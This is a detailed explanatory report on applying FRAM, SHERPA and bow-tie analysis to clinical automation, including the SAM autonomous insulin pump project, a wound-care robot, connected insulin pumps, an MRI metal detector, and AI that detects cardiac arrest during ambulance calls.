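The project did not include any intervention based on the model, so nobody has tested whether the team's suggestions would make infusions safer. The study also cannot show how often the adjustments go wrong. Clinicians explained that nurses remind doctors about missing prescriptions, but the paper does not report how many stayed missing. The unit could have found out by comparing its paper charts with the nurses' notes for a few weeks, which would have given it a baseline before any new pump arrived.

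## What the infusion study implied for an autonomous pump

### The SAM project

Furniss and colleagues carried out the infusion study as part of a larger project, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM). Human Reliability Associates, a safety consultancy, worked on it with NHS Digital and clinicians at Royal Derby Hospital. The University of York's project page lists three questions. What safety assurance do patients, healthcare professionals and regulators require? How well can existing methods evaluate highly automated infusion technology? Could those methods form the basis of a strategy that satisfies all three groups?

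SAM analysed a proposed device and did not test one on patients. The Health Research Authority's register entry for the study, *Safety assurance of autonomous IV medication management systems (SAM)*, mentions a prototype that can work with simulated data and is not used in clinical practice. The project's examples therefore describe a pump that the team imagined a designer might build.

Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020), in *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted a scale from the car industry to describe how much a pump does by itself. The scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). They put current smart pumps at level 2 because these can check the drug and the patient's identity automatically. A level 5 pump starts from a clinical guideline, such as one for giving insulin, and modifies the guideline as it learns how the patient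 responds.

The project page refers to four scenarios at different levels, but *Stakeholder perceptions of the safety and assurance of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Sujan, White and colleagues, 2022) describes three. All three involve the same patient, a 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes and sepsis who needs insulin.

| Task | Existing pump | Automated pump | Autonomous pump |
|---|---|---|---|
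| Check patient, nurse, prescription and syringe | Nurse compares about 70 pieces of information by hand | Barcodes | Barcodes |
| Enter the programme and the limits | Nurse | Pump, with no final human confirmation | Pump, with no final human confirmation |
| Choose the insulin protocol | Staff | Set in advance; the pump asks the nurse to step in if, for example, steroids may make it ineffective | Pump picks the best fit and adapts it to the patient |
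| Change the rate | Nurse, after reviewing blood results | Pump, following the protocol | Pump, from continuous readings and sometimes in advance |

The autonomous pump is allowed to change the dose only within set limits, but in these scenarios it also selects the limits, and nobody at the bedside confirms that they suit the patient. The safety of the limits would presumably depend on whoever maintains the drug library, so an analyst should probably move the function of maintaining the library from the background of the FRAM model to the foreground.

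### From spoken orders to a manual override

The FRAM study found that doctors sometimes give an order aloud and write it down later. A designer who knew only the written policy might program the software not to start without a prescription. Furniss and colleagues call such a design naive and warn that it "could be disastrous in urgent cases".

In the FRAM model, such a design makes the electronic order a precondition of "start the infusion". A routine antibiotic would be unaffected, but the noradrenaline infusion in the earlier example could not start. The pump therefore also needs a way to start without the electronic order.

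The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction*, the SAM team's guidance for developers, gives a short example. A nurse notices that a patient will probably need insulin that nobody has prescribed. The nurse finds the doctor, who gives a spoken order and will write the prescription later. The pump normally requires an electronic order but has a manual override. After an override, it sends the doctor reminders to complete the order.

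The reminder is as important as the override. With the proposed pump, software takes over the nurse's task of following up the written order. The software will still send the reminder when a nurse might forget because another patient is deteriorating. But a nurse can see that the doctor is in the middle of a resuscitation and wait, or can ask a different doctor. The requirement should therefore also cover what happens if the first doctor does not respond.

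The York case leaves two further problems unresolved. First, the barcode check compares the syringe with the prescription, among other things, but during an override there is no prescription. The automatic check would therefore be weakest in emergencies, when staff are most rushed. Second, an autonomous pump needs a target. Until the order arrives, it seems safer for the pump to hold the rate the nurse enters than to adjust the dose towards a target that no doctor has written down.

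### Handing control back to the nurse

Hospitals already treat patient handovers between clinicians as risky. An autonomous pump adds handovers between a machine and a person. The York guidance breaks these down into when to hand over, to whom, what to pass on and how.

In its example, insulin is not lowering a patient's blood sugar. The software predicts that it will lose control of the blood sugar and hands over before that happens (when). It signals the nurse to take over (to whom) and provides the reason, its dose history and its projection (what). It uses an audible alarm and an alert in the electronic record (how).

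It is hard to specify when the pump should alert the nurse. Sujan and colleagues interviewed a member of the hospital's education staff, who imagined a plan to give 1 or 2 millilitres of insulin an hour, with a maximum of 4. The pump has reached 4, but after 15 minutes the blood sugar is still 25. Should the pump go to 6, 8 or 12, and when should it report that something is wrong? Earlier alerts give the nurse more time to prepare, but more of them will be false.

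False alerts are already a problem with ordinary pumps. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, cite an intensive care study that counted 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. Infusion pumps produced 9.6 per cent of these, or about four an hour for each patient, and only about one in 13 of the pump alarms was true. If a new pump gives early warnings, nurses will have to notice them among all these alarms.

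The FRAM study can help decide who should receive the pump's alert, although the York case does not use it for this. The patient's own nurse may be at another bed doing a double check, or on a break while a colleague covers. The alert is an input to the function "respond to the alert", and the analyst can ask who performs that function at different times of day. A covering colleague will need more of the patient's history than the patient's own nurse would, and may not know that the pump has had problems for the past hour.

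The 2020 paper by Sujan and colleagues cites research showing that drivers can take up to 8 seconds to regain full control of a self-driving car, in which time a car on a motorway may travel over 200 metres. A nurse taking over an insulin infusion has much longer. The team chose insulin because people without clinical training understand blood sugar and because the protocol is fairly straightforward. Choosing insulin suited the interviews, but it makes handover look easier than it would be for noradrenaline, where a wrong rate can affect blood pressure within minutes.

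### What the nurse would stop noticing

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Nurses get some of it from tasks that a pump could take over. One intensive care nurse told Sujan and colleagues that changing a pump's settings is part of assessing the patient. At the bedside, the nurse talks to the patient and sees how they look, and relatives can see that the nurse is doing something. The nurse said that automating the adjustment "would probably only free up seconds".

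FRAM can represent this simply, by giving the function "adjust the rate" two outputs: the new rate and the nurse's up-to-date picture of the patient. Other functions use that picture as a resource. In the Derby unit, for example, a nurse questions an odd order because it does not fit what the nurse knows about the patient. If the pump adjusts the rate, the function still produces the new rate but no longer updates the nurse's picture. An analyst who had entered only the new rate as an output would conclude that the automation had changed nothing downstream.

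To compensate, the staff wanted feedback and alerts that would show what the pump was doing and whether it was checking the same things they would. A display can show the dose history, but it cannot easily replace looking at the patient, which was how the same nurse could tell "this is going to end badly". A designer might do better to keep some task that brings the nurse to the bed, even if a machine could do it.

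The pump needs situation awareness as well. The educator listed things that can alter a septic patient's blood sugar, including steroids, adrenaline, starting or stopping the feed, and whether staff have made up other drugs in dextrose (a sugar solution) or in saline. Each of these is the output of a function that somebody on the ward performs. The analyst can find out what data the pump needs by checking which of those functions are coupled to its software. In the earlier invented example, the pause in feeding had no such coupling.

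### Over-reliance

Staff who work with a reliable machine tend to stop questioning it. In the York guidance's example, a patient with sepsis needs tighter control of blood sugar than usual. The pump has managed septic patients successfully before, but this time it does not detect the need. It displays an explanation of its decisions, and a clinician trained in its likely mistakes spots the discrepancy and acts.

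The case ends well because the clinician reads the explanation and notices what is missing from it, which an over-reliant clinician would be less likely to do. The 2020 paper describes a driving study in which people received training and specific instruction on the limits of an autonomous car. Within a week they relied on it and spent most of their time reading or on their phones. In mammography, software that marked difficult images wrongly could make radiologists perform worse on them. Sujan and colleagues concede that the evidence for remedies such as explanations and clear accountability is "far from clear". Requiring the pump to explain itself is therefore a reasonable guess about what will help, but a hospital should not count it as a proven safeguard.

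Over-reliance also looks less like carelessness when an analyst treats it as a trade-off, because a nurse who verified every dose change would save no time by having the pump. According to the interview study, some researchers dispute the idea of over-reliance because it focuses attention on the individual rather than the organisation that introduced the machine.

Skills may also fade, and not always the ones a manager would expect. In a simulator study of 16 airline pilots, also cited in the 2020 paper, manual control was mostly intact even when the pilots rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation had taken over, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. By analogy, after a year with an autonomous pump, a nurse may still know how to type in a rate but be slower to judge what the rate should be. Training that covers only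 how to enter a rate would not maintain that judgment.

### Supervision and the uncertainty marker

A nurse using an ordinary pump has to know how to load and programme it. An autonomous pump also requires the nurse to supervise it, recognising when it is behaving inappropriately or when conditions have moved outside those it was designed for. One developer compared this to monitoring a nuclear power plant from a control room. People are poor at watching passively for long periods, so the pump has to signal when the nurse should check it.

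The York guidance proposes an uncertainty marker to alert the clinician when the software's decision is uncertain. Its example uses a sliding scale, a table that hospitals often use to set the insulin rate for each range of blood sugar, with different scales for patients who respond differently. The software estimates a 70 per cent chance that the patient should move to another scale and a 30 per cent chance that the present one is right, so it makes the change and activates the marker.

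In FRAM terms, the marker is an input to "review the change of scale", but the review is not a precondition of the change. The patient gets the new dose at once, and if the nurse is busy, the pump continues on a scale that has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong. The designer could make the nurse's approval a precondition. That would prevent some wrong changes, but it would also delay some correct ones, possibly for a long time on a busy shift.

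The percentages alone are also not enough to decide which scale the pump should use. Suppose the new scale gives more insulin. Changing to it wrongly would cause low blood sugar, and staying on the present scale wrongly would leave blood sugar high. If the first error counts as 3 units of harm and the second as 1, the expected harm is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for changing and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for staying. The pump should then stay on the present scale, even though that scale is probably the wrong one. The published example does not include this calculation, and clinicians would have to supply the harm values.

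A marker can show only the uncertainty that the software has calculated. If the software wrongly classifies the septic patient with 95 per cent confidence, for example, no marker appears. Nurses who have learned to check when they see a marker may also learn to assume that all is well when they don't, and would then be least likely to check when the software is confidently wrong. The team's remedies for supervision and for over-reliance may therefore work against each other, and somebody would need to test them together.

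### What 26 people thought of the idea

Between May and November 2019, Sujan and colleagues interviewed four former intensive care patients, 13 hospital staff, five technology developers and four people who worked in regulation and standards. Each interview lasted 20 to 45 minutes and used the insulin scenarios. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

Patients were generally positive, partly because they trusted the health service to introduce only safe equipment. But all four patients valued the company of nurses, and one expected the machines to do a good job but did not want to live with them continuously. If the pump frees nurses' time, other work may take them away from the bedside, so the pump could improve patients' blood sugar but leave them more isolated.

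Staff thought an autonomous pump could reduce mistakes such as wrong dose calculations. Some doubted that it would save them time, because their existing computer systems could take several minutes to accept an entry. Staff also wanted to keep control, and saw a manual override as a way to do so. The override would let nurses act on their responsibility for the patient, whereas in the FRAM study its purpose is to keep urgent treatment from stalling.

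That responsibility worried them. One nurse imagined a coroner's inquest into the death of a patient whose noradrenaline had stopped without warning from the pump, and said, "It's my pin number, it's still my patient", referring to a nurse's professional registration. Several interviewees expected the pump's detailed logs to make investigations easier. Others feared that clinicians would be blamed unless they could prove they were not at fault. A log records what the pump displayed, but it may not show that the nurse was holding another patient's airway open at the time.

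Developers and regulators mostly wanted to extend existing practice. One interviewee estimated that about 80 per cent of what the industry does for medical devices would apply to AI, with new standards for the rest. Software that keeps learning was the main difficulty, because regulators are used to approving a fixed product. One option is to lock the software, retrain a copy offline, and release the new version after testing. Another is for the developer and the regulator to agree in advance how far the software may change without fresh approval. Locking does not suit the project's level 5 pump well, because that pump learns each patient's insulin needs during treatment.

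None of the participants had used an autonomous infusion pump, so the interviews are evidence of what they expected and cared about. All were in the United Kingdom, and the interviews took place before the pandemic. With four patients, the study can show that a concern exists but not how common it is.

### Where the recommendations come from

SAM ended with six recommendations. York's list does not give the evidence behind each one, so the right-hand column below matches them to the published studies by content.

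| Recommendation | Main support |
|---|---|
| Developers should consider the patient's experience and relationship with clinicians | Interviews, above all with patients |
| Hospitals should train staff to keep core clinical skills and to know the limits of AI | Interviews, and research on automation in other industries |
| Hospitals should consider new AI specialist roles | The 2020 paper's analysis of supervision |
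| Hazard analysis should cover the whole clinical pathway or system | FRAM and the project's two other methods of analysis |
| Developers should design for situation awareness, handover and performance variability | FRAM for performance variability; interviews and task analysis for the rest |
| Regulators should promote existing good practice and set up integrated safety governance for AI | Interviews with developers and regulators |

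FRAM contributed less than the project's reputation as a FRAM study might suggest, and even the override may not depend on it. According to the 2020 paper, the four pump cases came from a task analysis, a method for predicting human error called SHERPA, and interviews with ten more clinicians. The paper does not mention FRAM as a source, and it reports that this other work found nurses sometimes give a drug before seeking the prescription. But the FRAM analysis and the other work are not independent, because the same Derby clinicians contributed to both.

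A designer could thus have learned about spoken orders by asking a nurse. The FRAM model also connects those orders to later work. It includes the reminder needed after a spoken order, and it would lead an analyst to ask which other functions, such as the barcode check, use the written prescription and what they do without it.

### What a model of present work can predict

The FRAM study supports a design requirement most strongly when it shows that the pump would prevent something staff now do. For example, if staff depend on spoken orders and the pump cannot accept them, an analyst can identify the problem before anybody builds the device. Scarce access points raise a similar problem. The autonomous pump takes continuous readings through a central venous sampling device, which would presumably occupy part of a central line, and Derby's nurses already struggle to fit 10 or more infusions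 into a few access points. The pump could therefore improve the control of insulin while delaying other drugs, a conflict that none of the four York cases covers.

Predictions about how staff will respond are much weaker. Once the override exists, nurses might use it only in emergencies, or routinely because it is quicker than finding a doctor. Doctors might start entering orders from another ward and give fewer of them aloud. The FRAM model of the present unit is compatible with all these responses. Each would create new work-as-done, with its own variability, so the analyst would have to model the unit again. Furniss and colleagues leave the effects of new technology on the management of variability to future work.

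Experience with earlier technology supports this caution. HSSIB's *Procurement, usability and adoption of ‘smart’ infusion pumps*, an English safety investigation, found that smart pumps, which are meant to prevent wrong doses, can introduce new risks. The interview study adds that the few evaluations of healthcare AI in real use generally found that it improved the joint performance of people and software less than earlier tests on stored data had suggested.

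A practical next step would be to test a prototype on a simulated ward. Nurses could use it with simulated patients while the researchers staged a spoken order, a call to another bed and a wrong change of scale without a marker. The team could measure how often nurses used the override and how long the written order took to arrive. Over-reliance is likely to develop as nurses become familiar with the pump over a year, which a simulation would not reproduce, so a hospital would need to take the same measurements after introducing a real pump.

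### Later work

The recommendations have gone mainly into professional guidance. York reports that the project team took them to the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, to NHSX (then a digital unit of the health service) and to the standards body BSI. The institute published a white paper on healthcare AI, which *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Pool and Salmon, 2022) condensed for clinical readers. The principles include situation awareness, automation bias and workload, which AI can increase as well as reduce. Sujan returned to the argument in a 2023 book chapter, which uses two healthcare examples to argue that designers need a systems approach from the outset. Patient Safety Learning's *Looking at the Safety of AI from a Systems Perspective* (2023) summarises the chapter.

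No one seems to have published a test of a pump built to these recommendations. Mamdani and colleagues, a panel of pharmacists and informatics specialists from the United States and Canada, wrote in March 2026 that they knew of no AI algorithm in any smart pump, and automatic dose adjustment was still among their proposals. One obstacle is that many pumps still have no access to laboratory results or vital signs. Only 9 to 15 per cent of American hospitals had connected their pumps to the electronic record by 2021.

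The panel agrees with the SAM team that people should validate the software's recommendations, and its top priority is to limit alarms to those that matter clinically. The two differ on bedside checks. The panel proposes remote monitoring on a mobile device, which it says would save time because clinicians could oversee an infusion without frequent bedside checks. But the Derby nurse checked the pumps while assessing the patient, and remote monitoring would remove part of that assessment. The 2020 paper draws a parallel with plans to control unmanned ships from the shore, where operators no longer feel how the vessel is moving.

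## Other clinical AI, robots and connected devices studied with FRAM

Apart from the infusion pump, only a few healthcare FRAM studies deal with robots, connected devices or software that makes decisions. Most of the models in this field contain only people's work. All of the 104 FRAM diagrams that Luijcks and colleagues reviewed included functions performed by people, but only 25 included one performed by technology.

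### A robot assistant for wound care

When a surgical patient needs a new dressing, a nurse or doctor treats the wound, and an assistant may open packages and hand over materials. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* considers what a robot would need in order to take over the assistant's job. The researchers observed 28 dressing changes at a university hospital in Munich, in patients who had had their gallbladder removed or an abdominal wall hernia repaired.

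An assistant is useful mainly because of the hygiene rules. Clinicians must not touch the outside of a sterile package with the gloves they will use on the wound, and they must change gloves and disinfect their hands before reaching into shared supplies. If somebody else handles the packages, the clinician can keep working.

The researchers put a scanner on the dressing trolley and recorded every item used. They also logged events with key presses, such as the clinician making a request or the assistant waiting. They had first logged how long each person spoke, but the clinician and patient talked almost constantly, and the few requests to the assistant did not show up in the pattern. Finally, they interviewed a medical student, a senior physician and a hygiene expert.

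Their FRAM model shows the clinician's tasks above the assistant's. The assistant's work falls into five groups, such as cleaning the wound or removing a drain, and within a group the assistant gets an item, opens it and hands it over. The model treats materials as resources and specifies whether a function needs all of the listed items or any one of them. Some functions also have to wait for information. For example, the assistant may not know which dressing to open until the wound is visible.

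The table matches the unwritten rules to what each would require of a robot.

| How a good assistant behaves | What a robot would need |
|---|---|
| Asks few questions, so as not to interrupt | Work out what is needed from the operation, the last dressing, the doctor's orders, what it sees and what the clinician requests |
| Prepares the usual items for a task without a request for each | Know which items belong together, and prepare several of the same kind at once |
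| Stands ready with an item until the clinician reaches for it | Show by its position that it is ready, and respond to movement |
| Picks out what matters from the conversation with the patient | Understand speech, and keep it confidential |
| Avoids undermining the clinician in front of the patient | Offer suggestions instead of corrections |

The last rule comes from the interviews. Patients would hear a robot correct the clinician, and might lose trust in a clinician who ignored it. The hygiene expert suggested that the robot go through the list of items before anyone approaches the bed, much as surgical teams pause for a final check before an operation. During the treatment, the robot would then communicate without words.

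Some of these rules conflict. A robot that asks few questions but prepares items in advance will sometimes guess wrong, and a sterile package cannot be resealed. The researchers would have the robot focus on common items, especially small dressings, even though rare ones may then need an extra step from the clinician. That should reduce wrong guesses, though probably not in the complicated cases where an assistant helps most.

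No robot took part in the study, and none appears in the model. The researchers say that each of the human assistant's functions can be translated into an ability of the robot. This is a sensible start to a specification, but a robot also creates work that a human assistant does not. Somebody has to charge it and pick up what it drops, and the clinician may have to check that it keeps the materials sterile. An analyst would need to add these functions before using the model to judge whether the robot saves time.

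The researchers also extend their principles to any medical treatment of a patient who is awake, which is a broad conclusion to draw from two kinds of operation on one ward. In an emergency, for instance, an assistant who repeats an order aloud to confirm it may be more useful than one who stays quiet.

### An insulin pump, an app and a smart bracelet

*Developing Reliable Digital Healthcare Service Using Semi-Quantitative Functional Resonance Analysis* (Zhou, Matsubara and Takada, 2023) divides the use of an insulin pump for people with diabetes into 14 functions. The model covers the device's software through the function "calculate insulin dosage", which the pump's controller performs. The other functions include training the patient, refilling the insulin and requesting an ambulance.

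Zhou and colleagues adapted probabilities from earlier FRAM studies and ran a Monte Carlo simulation similar to the one that Patriarca and colleagues developed for aviation. They used no observations or interviews. They assumed that any function performed by a machine, a computer program or AI is on time in 90 per cent of cases, too early in 4 per cent, too late in 4 per cent and omitted in 2 per cent, although a worked example in the paper uses 85 per cent for "on time". Nothing in the description of the controller suggests that it learns from data, so this is a study of automation more than of AI.

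The simulation flagged five functions as needing attention: measuring the blood sugar, delivering the insulin, alerting the patient, refilling the insulin and taking the patient to hospital. It did not flag the dose calculation, but this is little evidence that the doses are right, because a function's score measures the variability that reaches it from upstream. A bad dose would affect the score for delivering the insulin.

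Even there, the formula can make a late and imprecise dose look harmless. Delivery depends on three upstream functions: calculating the dose, refilling the insulin and replacing it regularly. The formula multiplies their three scores together. A dose that is too late (3, doubled to 6) and imprecise (4, doubled to 8) scores 6 × 8 = 48, three times the threshold of 16. An output that is on time and precise scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the patient refills and replaces the insulin perfectly, the result is therefore 48 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 3, which is below the threshold.

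The most useful finding is that a patient whose blood sugar falls very low may lose consciousness and be unable to call an ambulance, even though the patient is the one who normally makes that call. An analyst can discover this without the simulation by asking who performs the function.

Zhou and colleagues propose the app links and the smart bracelet to address such problems. The pump would send its insulin and battery levels to an app on the patient's phone, which would warn the patient when either was low. The bracelet would report the patient's location and heart rate to help detect low blood sugar. The app would also connect to the hospital and the emergency centre, so that an ambulance could come without a call from the patient. They also propose that the pump check whether the patient has attached it properly.

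Luijcks and colleagues cite the bracelet as an example of a consequence drawn from a FRAM analysis. It was only a proposal, and the researchers behind it did not add it to the FRAM model and rerun the simulation. They drew the revised system in a different type of diagram. To model it in FRAM, they would have had to ask who charges the bracelet, what happens when the phone is in another room, and how the emergency centre deals with a false alarm. They acknowledge that the links could create new privacy and data security problems, and they planned to interview patients and healthcare teams later.

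### A pressure chamber and an MRI room

Fargnoli, Murgianu and Tronci (2024), in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) Application in the Healthcare Sector*, study a fire in a hyperbaric chamber, where patients breathe oxygen at high pressure, and the procedure for entering an MRI room. They offer the two analyses as a reference for assessing "interoperable" medical devices, meaning devices that can work together and exchange data, but neither analysis involves AI or examines data exchange between devices. Both are still relevant here because they show how staff work around alarms and checks.

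The fire killed ten patients and a nurse in Milan in 1997. The researchers worked from accident reports with the help of a maintenance engineer, and described the treatment as seven functions. Three of these had departed from the procedure. A patient had entered with a gas-operated hand warmer, which probably started the fire. Staff had added zips to the patients' hoods to make them easier to wear, and leaking oxygen raised the level in the chamber to 27 per cent, when it should have stayed at 23. Nobody had checked the fire-extinguishing system, whose water tank was empty.

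The chamber also had a high-oxygen alarm. Operators knew that the altered hoods leaked, so they usually set the alarm to sound only above 27 per cent. A model that only listed the alarm as a safeguard would have left this out. The analyst needs to include a function for setting the threshold and ask what the people who set it are trying to avoid.

Fargnoli and colleagues argue that the hand warmer alone might have injured only one patient. The altered hoods fit FRAM's idea of everyday adjustment well, because staff regarded the change as normal and had a good reason for it. The empty tank is harder to describe as ordinary variation, because it was a safety system that did not work and any competent inspection should have found it. The researchers call the case mainly illustrative, since they could not interview the people involved.

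They did interview staff for the model of the MRI room, which was in an Italian public hospital. The scanner's magnet can pull metal objects towards it with great force, so staff are supposed to check everyone with a handheld metal detector. Of the model's 14 functions, this check was the weak point. Hospital workers sometimes skipped it when they came in to fetch documents, and there was no later check for staff before the door. Emergency patients often went straight to the scanner.

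The researchers and hospital experts therefore added a function to the model in which people pass a fixed detector outside the MRI room. The detector would give a visible and audible alarm. The medical staff considered this feasible. The article does not report that the hospital installed the detector or counted how often people brought metal into the room afterwards.

The new detector warns people but does not lock the door, so a team with an urgent patient could still go past it. The analyst should add "respond to the alarm" as a function and ask who would do it in an emergency. The study also left out the MRI unit's connections with the rest of the hospital, including the emergency department, which sends many of the patients who miss the checks. An earlier warning from that department might give the MRI staff time to check these patients properly.

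### AI that listens to ambulance calls

Besides the infusion pump, Sujan's 2023 book chapter discusses software that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls. Call handlers miss about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital, and each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by 10 per cent. The software, made by the Danish company Corti, analyses the call and alerts the call handler, who makes the decision.

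*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and Habli, 2022) sets out the plan for a project with the Welsh Ambulance Service. The plan includes interviews with 15 to 20 staff, a hazard analysis, tests in a simulated setting, and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The project does not appear to use FRAM, which is not mentioned in the plan, on the University of York's project page, *ASsuring Safe artificial Intelligence in ambulance Service 999 Triaging (ASSIST)*, or in Patient Safety Learning's summary of the chapter. According to York, the team had analysed the interviews and started on the safety case, but still had to adapt and test the software.

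In a Danish trial that Sujan and colleagues cite, the software recognised cardiac arrests better than call handlers did, but call handlers who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those without alerts. The trial measured accuracy and speed, and did not investigate why the alerts made so little difference. FRAM would suit that question.

An invented example illustrates how this can happen. Suppose 100 emergency calls concern a cardiac arrest, and the call handlers recognise 75 of the arrests unaided. The software flags 12 of the other 25, but the call handlers act on only four of those alerts. The number of recognised arrests rises from 75 to 79, an increase that a trial could easily fail to distinguish from chance. Making the software more accurate would help less than finding out why the call handlers disregarded eight correct alerts.

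An analyst would look at the call handler's situation when the alert arrives. The call handler may still be trying to get the address, may already have decided that the patient has fainted, or may have had several false alerts that day. It also matters whether call handlers are allowed to ignore an alert. If the ambulance service required them to start chest compression instructions after every alert, they would miss fewer cardiac arrests, but more callers would start compressions on people who do not need them.

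The software's performance may also vary with the caller. Corti had trained it on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. In Wales it would also have to understand Welsh, but few callers report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there would be little to train it on. Getting access to suitable recordings can also be difficult. *Information governance as a socio-technical process* (Rees, Holding and Sujan, 2023) reports that the arrangements for sharing data to check the safety of healthcare AI are complex and still changing, and that developers, health services and regulators can be unsure what the law requires. In a FRAM model of the whole project, training and testing would both depend on the function "share the call recordings".

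### Clinical AI without a FRAM model

Luijcks and colleagues report that four of the 68 studies in their review used a simulation or AI instead of a physical setting, but they do not say which four. Judging by the titles in their reference list, likely candidates include the insulin pump study and the study in which Sujan, Slater and Crumpton used language models to build FRAM models. Two other candidates are about simulation exercises, one by MacKinnon and colleagues (2021) on safety in simulated care and one by Ransolin and colleagues (2025) on hazards in hospital buildings. None of these studies appears, from its title, to involve a learning system that assesses or treats patients.

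Two more titles in the list come closer to clinical software. Hogerwaard and colleagues (2023) studied the introduction of barcode technology on infusion pumps in operating rooms. A barcode scanner is a connected device but not AI. Damoiseaux-Volman and colleagues (2021) studied falls and delirium in older hospital patients, including preferences for clinical decision support software. Researchers can study such preferences before anyone chooses a tool.

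No title in the review concerns AI that sorts scans by urgency, warns of sepsis, writes clinical notes or chats with patients. Web searches for FRAM with clinical AI, radiology AI and decision support also found no FRAM model of such a system from 2025 or 2026. However, those searches did not include sepsis alerts, note-taking or chatbots by name, and the review covers only English-language journal articles up to December 2025, so a relevant conference paper or very recent study may exist.

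An analyst would have the most existing work to build on in sepsis. McNab and colleagues modelled how Scottish primary care handles possible sepsis cases, and Raben and colleagues (2018) analysed 40 activities in the early detection of sepsis, performed by nurses, doctors, secretaries, health workers and laboratory technicians. An analyst could add an alert to either model and identify what it needs to work. For example, an alert that relies on temperature and blood pressure cannot help the receptionist who takes the first call, because nobody has measured them yet.

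### Preparing for a device and watching one in use

The table compares the cases by the same questions. The ambulance software is included for contrast.

| Device | Stage | Is the device a function in the model? | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot for wound care | Idea | No, a human assistant does the work | 28 observations, three interviews | Requirements for a robot |
| Insulin pump | Established technology | Yes, the controller calculates the dose | Assumed probabilities | Proposals for an app, a bracelet and other changes |
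| Hyperbaric chamber | In use at the time of the fire | No separate function for the oxygen alarm | Accident reports, one engineer | An explanation of the fire |
| Metal detector for an MRI room | Proposal | Yes, in the revised model | Staff interviews | A detector that staff considered feasible |
| Ambulance call software | Preparation for use in Wales | No FRAM model | Staff interviews | Requirements for a safety case |

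In most of these studies, researchers describe what people do now, or are supposed to do, and use this to work out what a new device should be able to do. None of these teams then observed staff using the device they had proposed.

The hyperbaric chamber analysis is the only one in the table that covers changes staff made to a device they used every day. The researchers had to reconstruct those changes from reports written after eleven people had died. Staff altered the hoods because patients found them hard to wear, then adjusted the alarm because the hoods leaked. Nurses working with a slow robot might similarly start opening packages in advance to save time, which would leave sterile materials exposed for longer.

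## How FRAM compares with other safety methods

The SAM team applied three methods to the same infusion scenarios and found a different kind of problem with each, any of which could harm the same patient. They used FRAM to ask why prescriptions are rarely complete. They used SHERPA, a human-error method based on task analysis, to ask how a label could end up on the wrong syringe. They used bow-tie analysis, which maps the barriers around a hazard, to ask what happens if an autonomous pump operates as if it were authorized to exceed clinical guidelines when it is not.

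### An incomplete order and a mislabelled syringe

An analyst using FRAM finds the incomplete prescription by asking how the output of "order the medication" varies on ordinary days and what doctors and nurses gain from the variation. This works even if nobody has made a mistake. However, the analyst may never find the mislabelled syringe, because mislabelling, like mistyping a rate, is a slip rather than an adjustment, and a nurse describing a normal shift is unlikely to mention it.

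SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach) dates from the nuclear industry of the 1980s. The analyst divides a job into tasks and subtasks until each step is small enough to examine, such as "attach the label to the syringe", and then compares each step with a standard list of errors. The version that Sujan and colleagues used in their 2024 comparison with FRAM lists 24 errors, grouped under actions, checks, retrieving information, communication and selection. One of the action errors, "right action on wrong object", describes a nurse attaching a correct label to the wrong syringe. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequences, the conditions that make it more likely, and possible remedies. One remedy here might be to finish and label each syringe before starting the next.

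SHERPA's list of error types helps the analyst find errors that staff would not think to raise, but the analyst applies it to one step at a time. A SHERPA table could record "prescription incomplete" as a doctor's error, with workload as a contributing condition. It would probably not show that the nurse deliberately goes ahead, or that someone has to get the missing details later.

### The pump that exceeds its authority

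A bow-tie diagram has the feared event in the middle. The threats that could lead to it are on the left, with the barriers meant to stop them, and the possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers meant to limit the harm. For the SAM question, the feared event could be the pump giving more insulin than the guideline allows, without permission.

In an illustrative example, one threat is that the software registers a nurse's silencing of an alarm as approval. Requiring the nurse to enter a separate confirmation is a barrier against this. On the other side of the diagram, a low-blood-sugar alarm and a nurse who responds with glucose would limit the harm. A manager can see at a glance where a threat has no barrier.

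The diagram can also make barriers look more independent than they are. Suppose the confirmation and the response to the alarm each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 100. But if both fail whenever, and only when, a covering colleague who does not know the pump is at the bedside, they fail together one time in ten. In a FRAM model, both functions would depend on the same resource, a nurse who knows the pump, so the analyst would be more likely to notice that they can fail together.

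Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against bow-tie analysis for their study of AI systems. They argue that it traces harm to the failure of individual parts and needs a clear triggering event, which a gradual problem may not have. The SAM example suggests the first objection is a little too strong, since a pump can exceed its authority without any part failing. But analysts have to think of such an event before they can draw a bow-tie around it.

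### One ward, two methods and the same analyst

The SAM team warned against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons. The results depend on who does the analysis, and an analyst who applies two methods in turn brings what they learned from the first to the second. Even if the team found the labelling error only with SHERPA, another team might have found it with FRAM.

The 2024 comparison has the same weakness but gives more detail. One researcher used both SHERPA and FRAM to study how staff respond when a patient deteriorates after an operation in the 54-bed English surgical emergency unit mentioned earlier. Both analyses covered the nurse's checks of vital signs, such as blood pressure and temperature.

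In the SHERPA analysis, the error was that the nurse did the checks very late or not at all. The contributing conditions were workload, staffing and missing equipment, and the remedies were enough staff and equipment. With FRAM, the researcher learned that a nurse may delay a check because the patient is asleep or because another patient seems to need attention more. Doctors worried about a patient may ask for more frequent checks and an earlier call than the official score requires. But if nurses raise too many concerns, colleagues may respond less to each one.

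SHERPA was better at identifying small slips that could have serious results, such as a nurse giving a doctor the wrong patient's details or a doctor selecting the wrong patient on the computer. Sujan and colleagues add that analysts can examine a device's interface in much more depth with task analysis than they normally would with FRAM. However, the task hierarchy had no convenient place for a decision such as not calling a doctor because a high score is normal for that patient.

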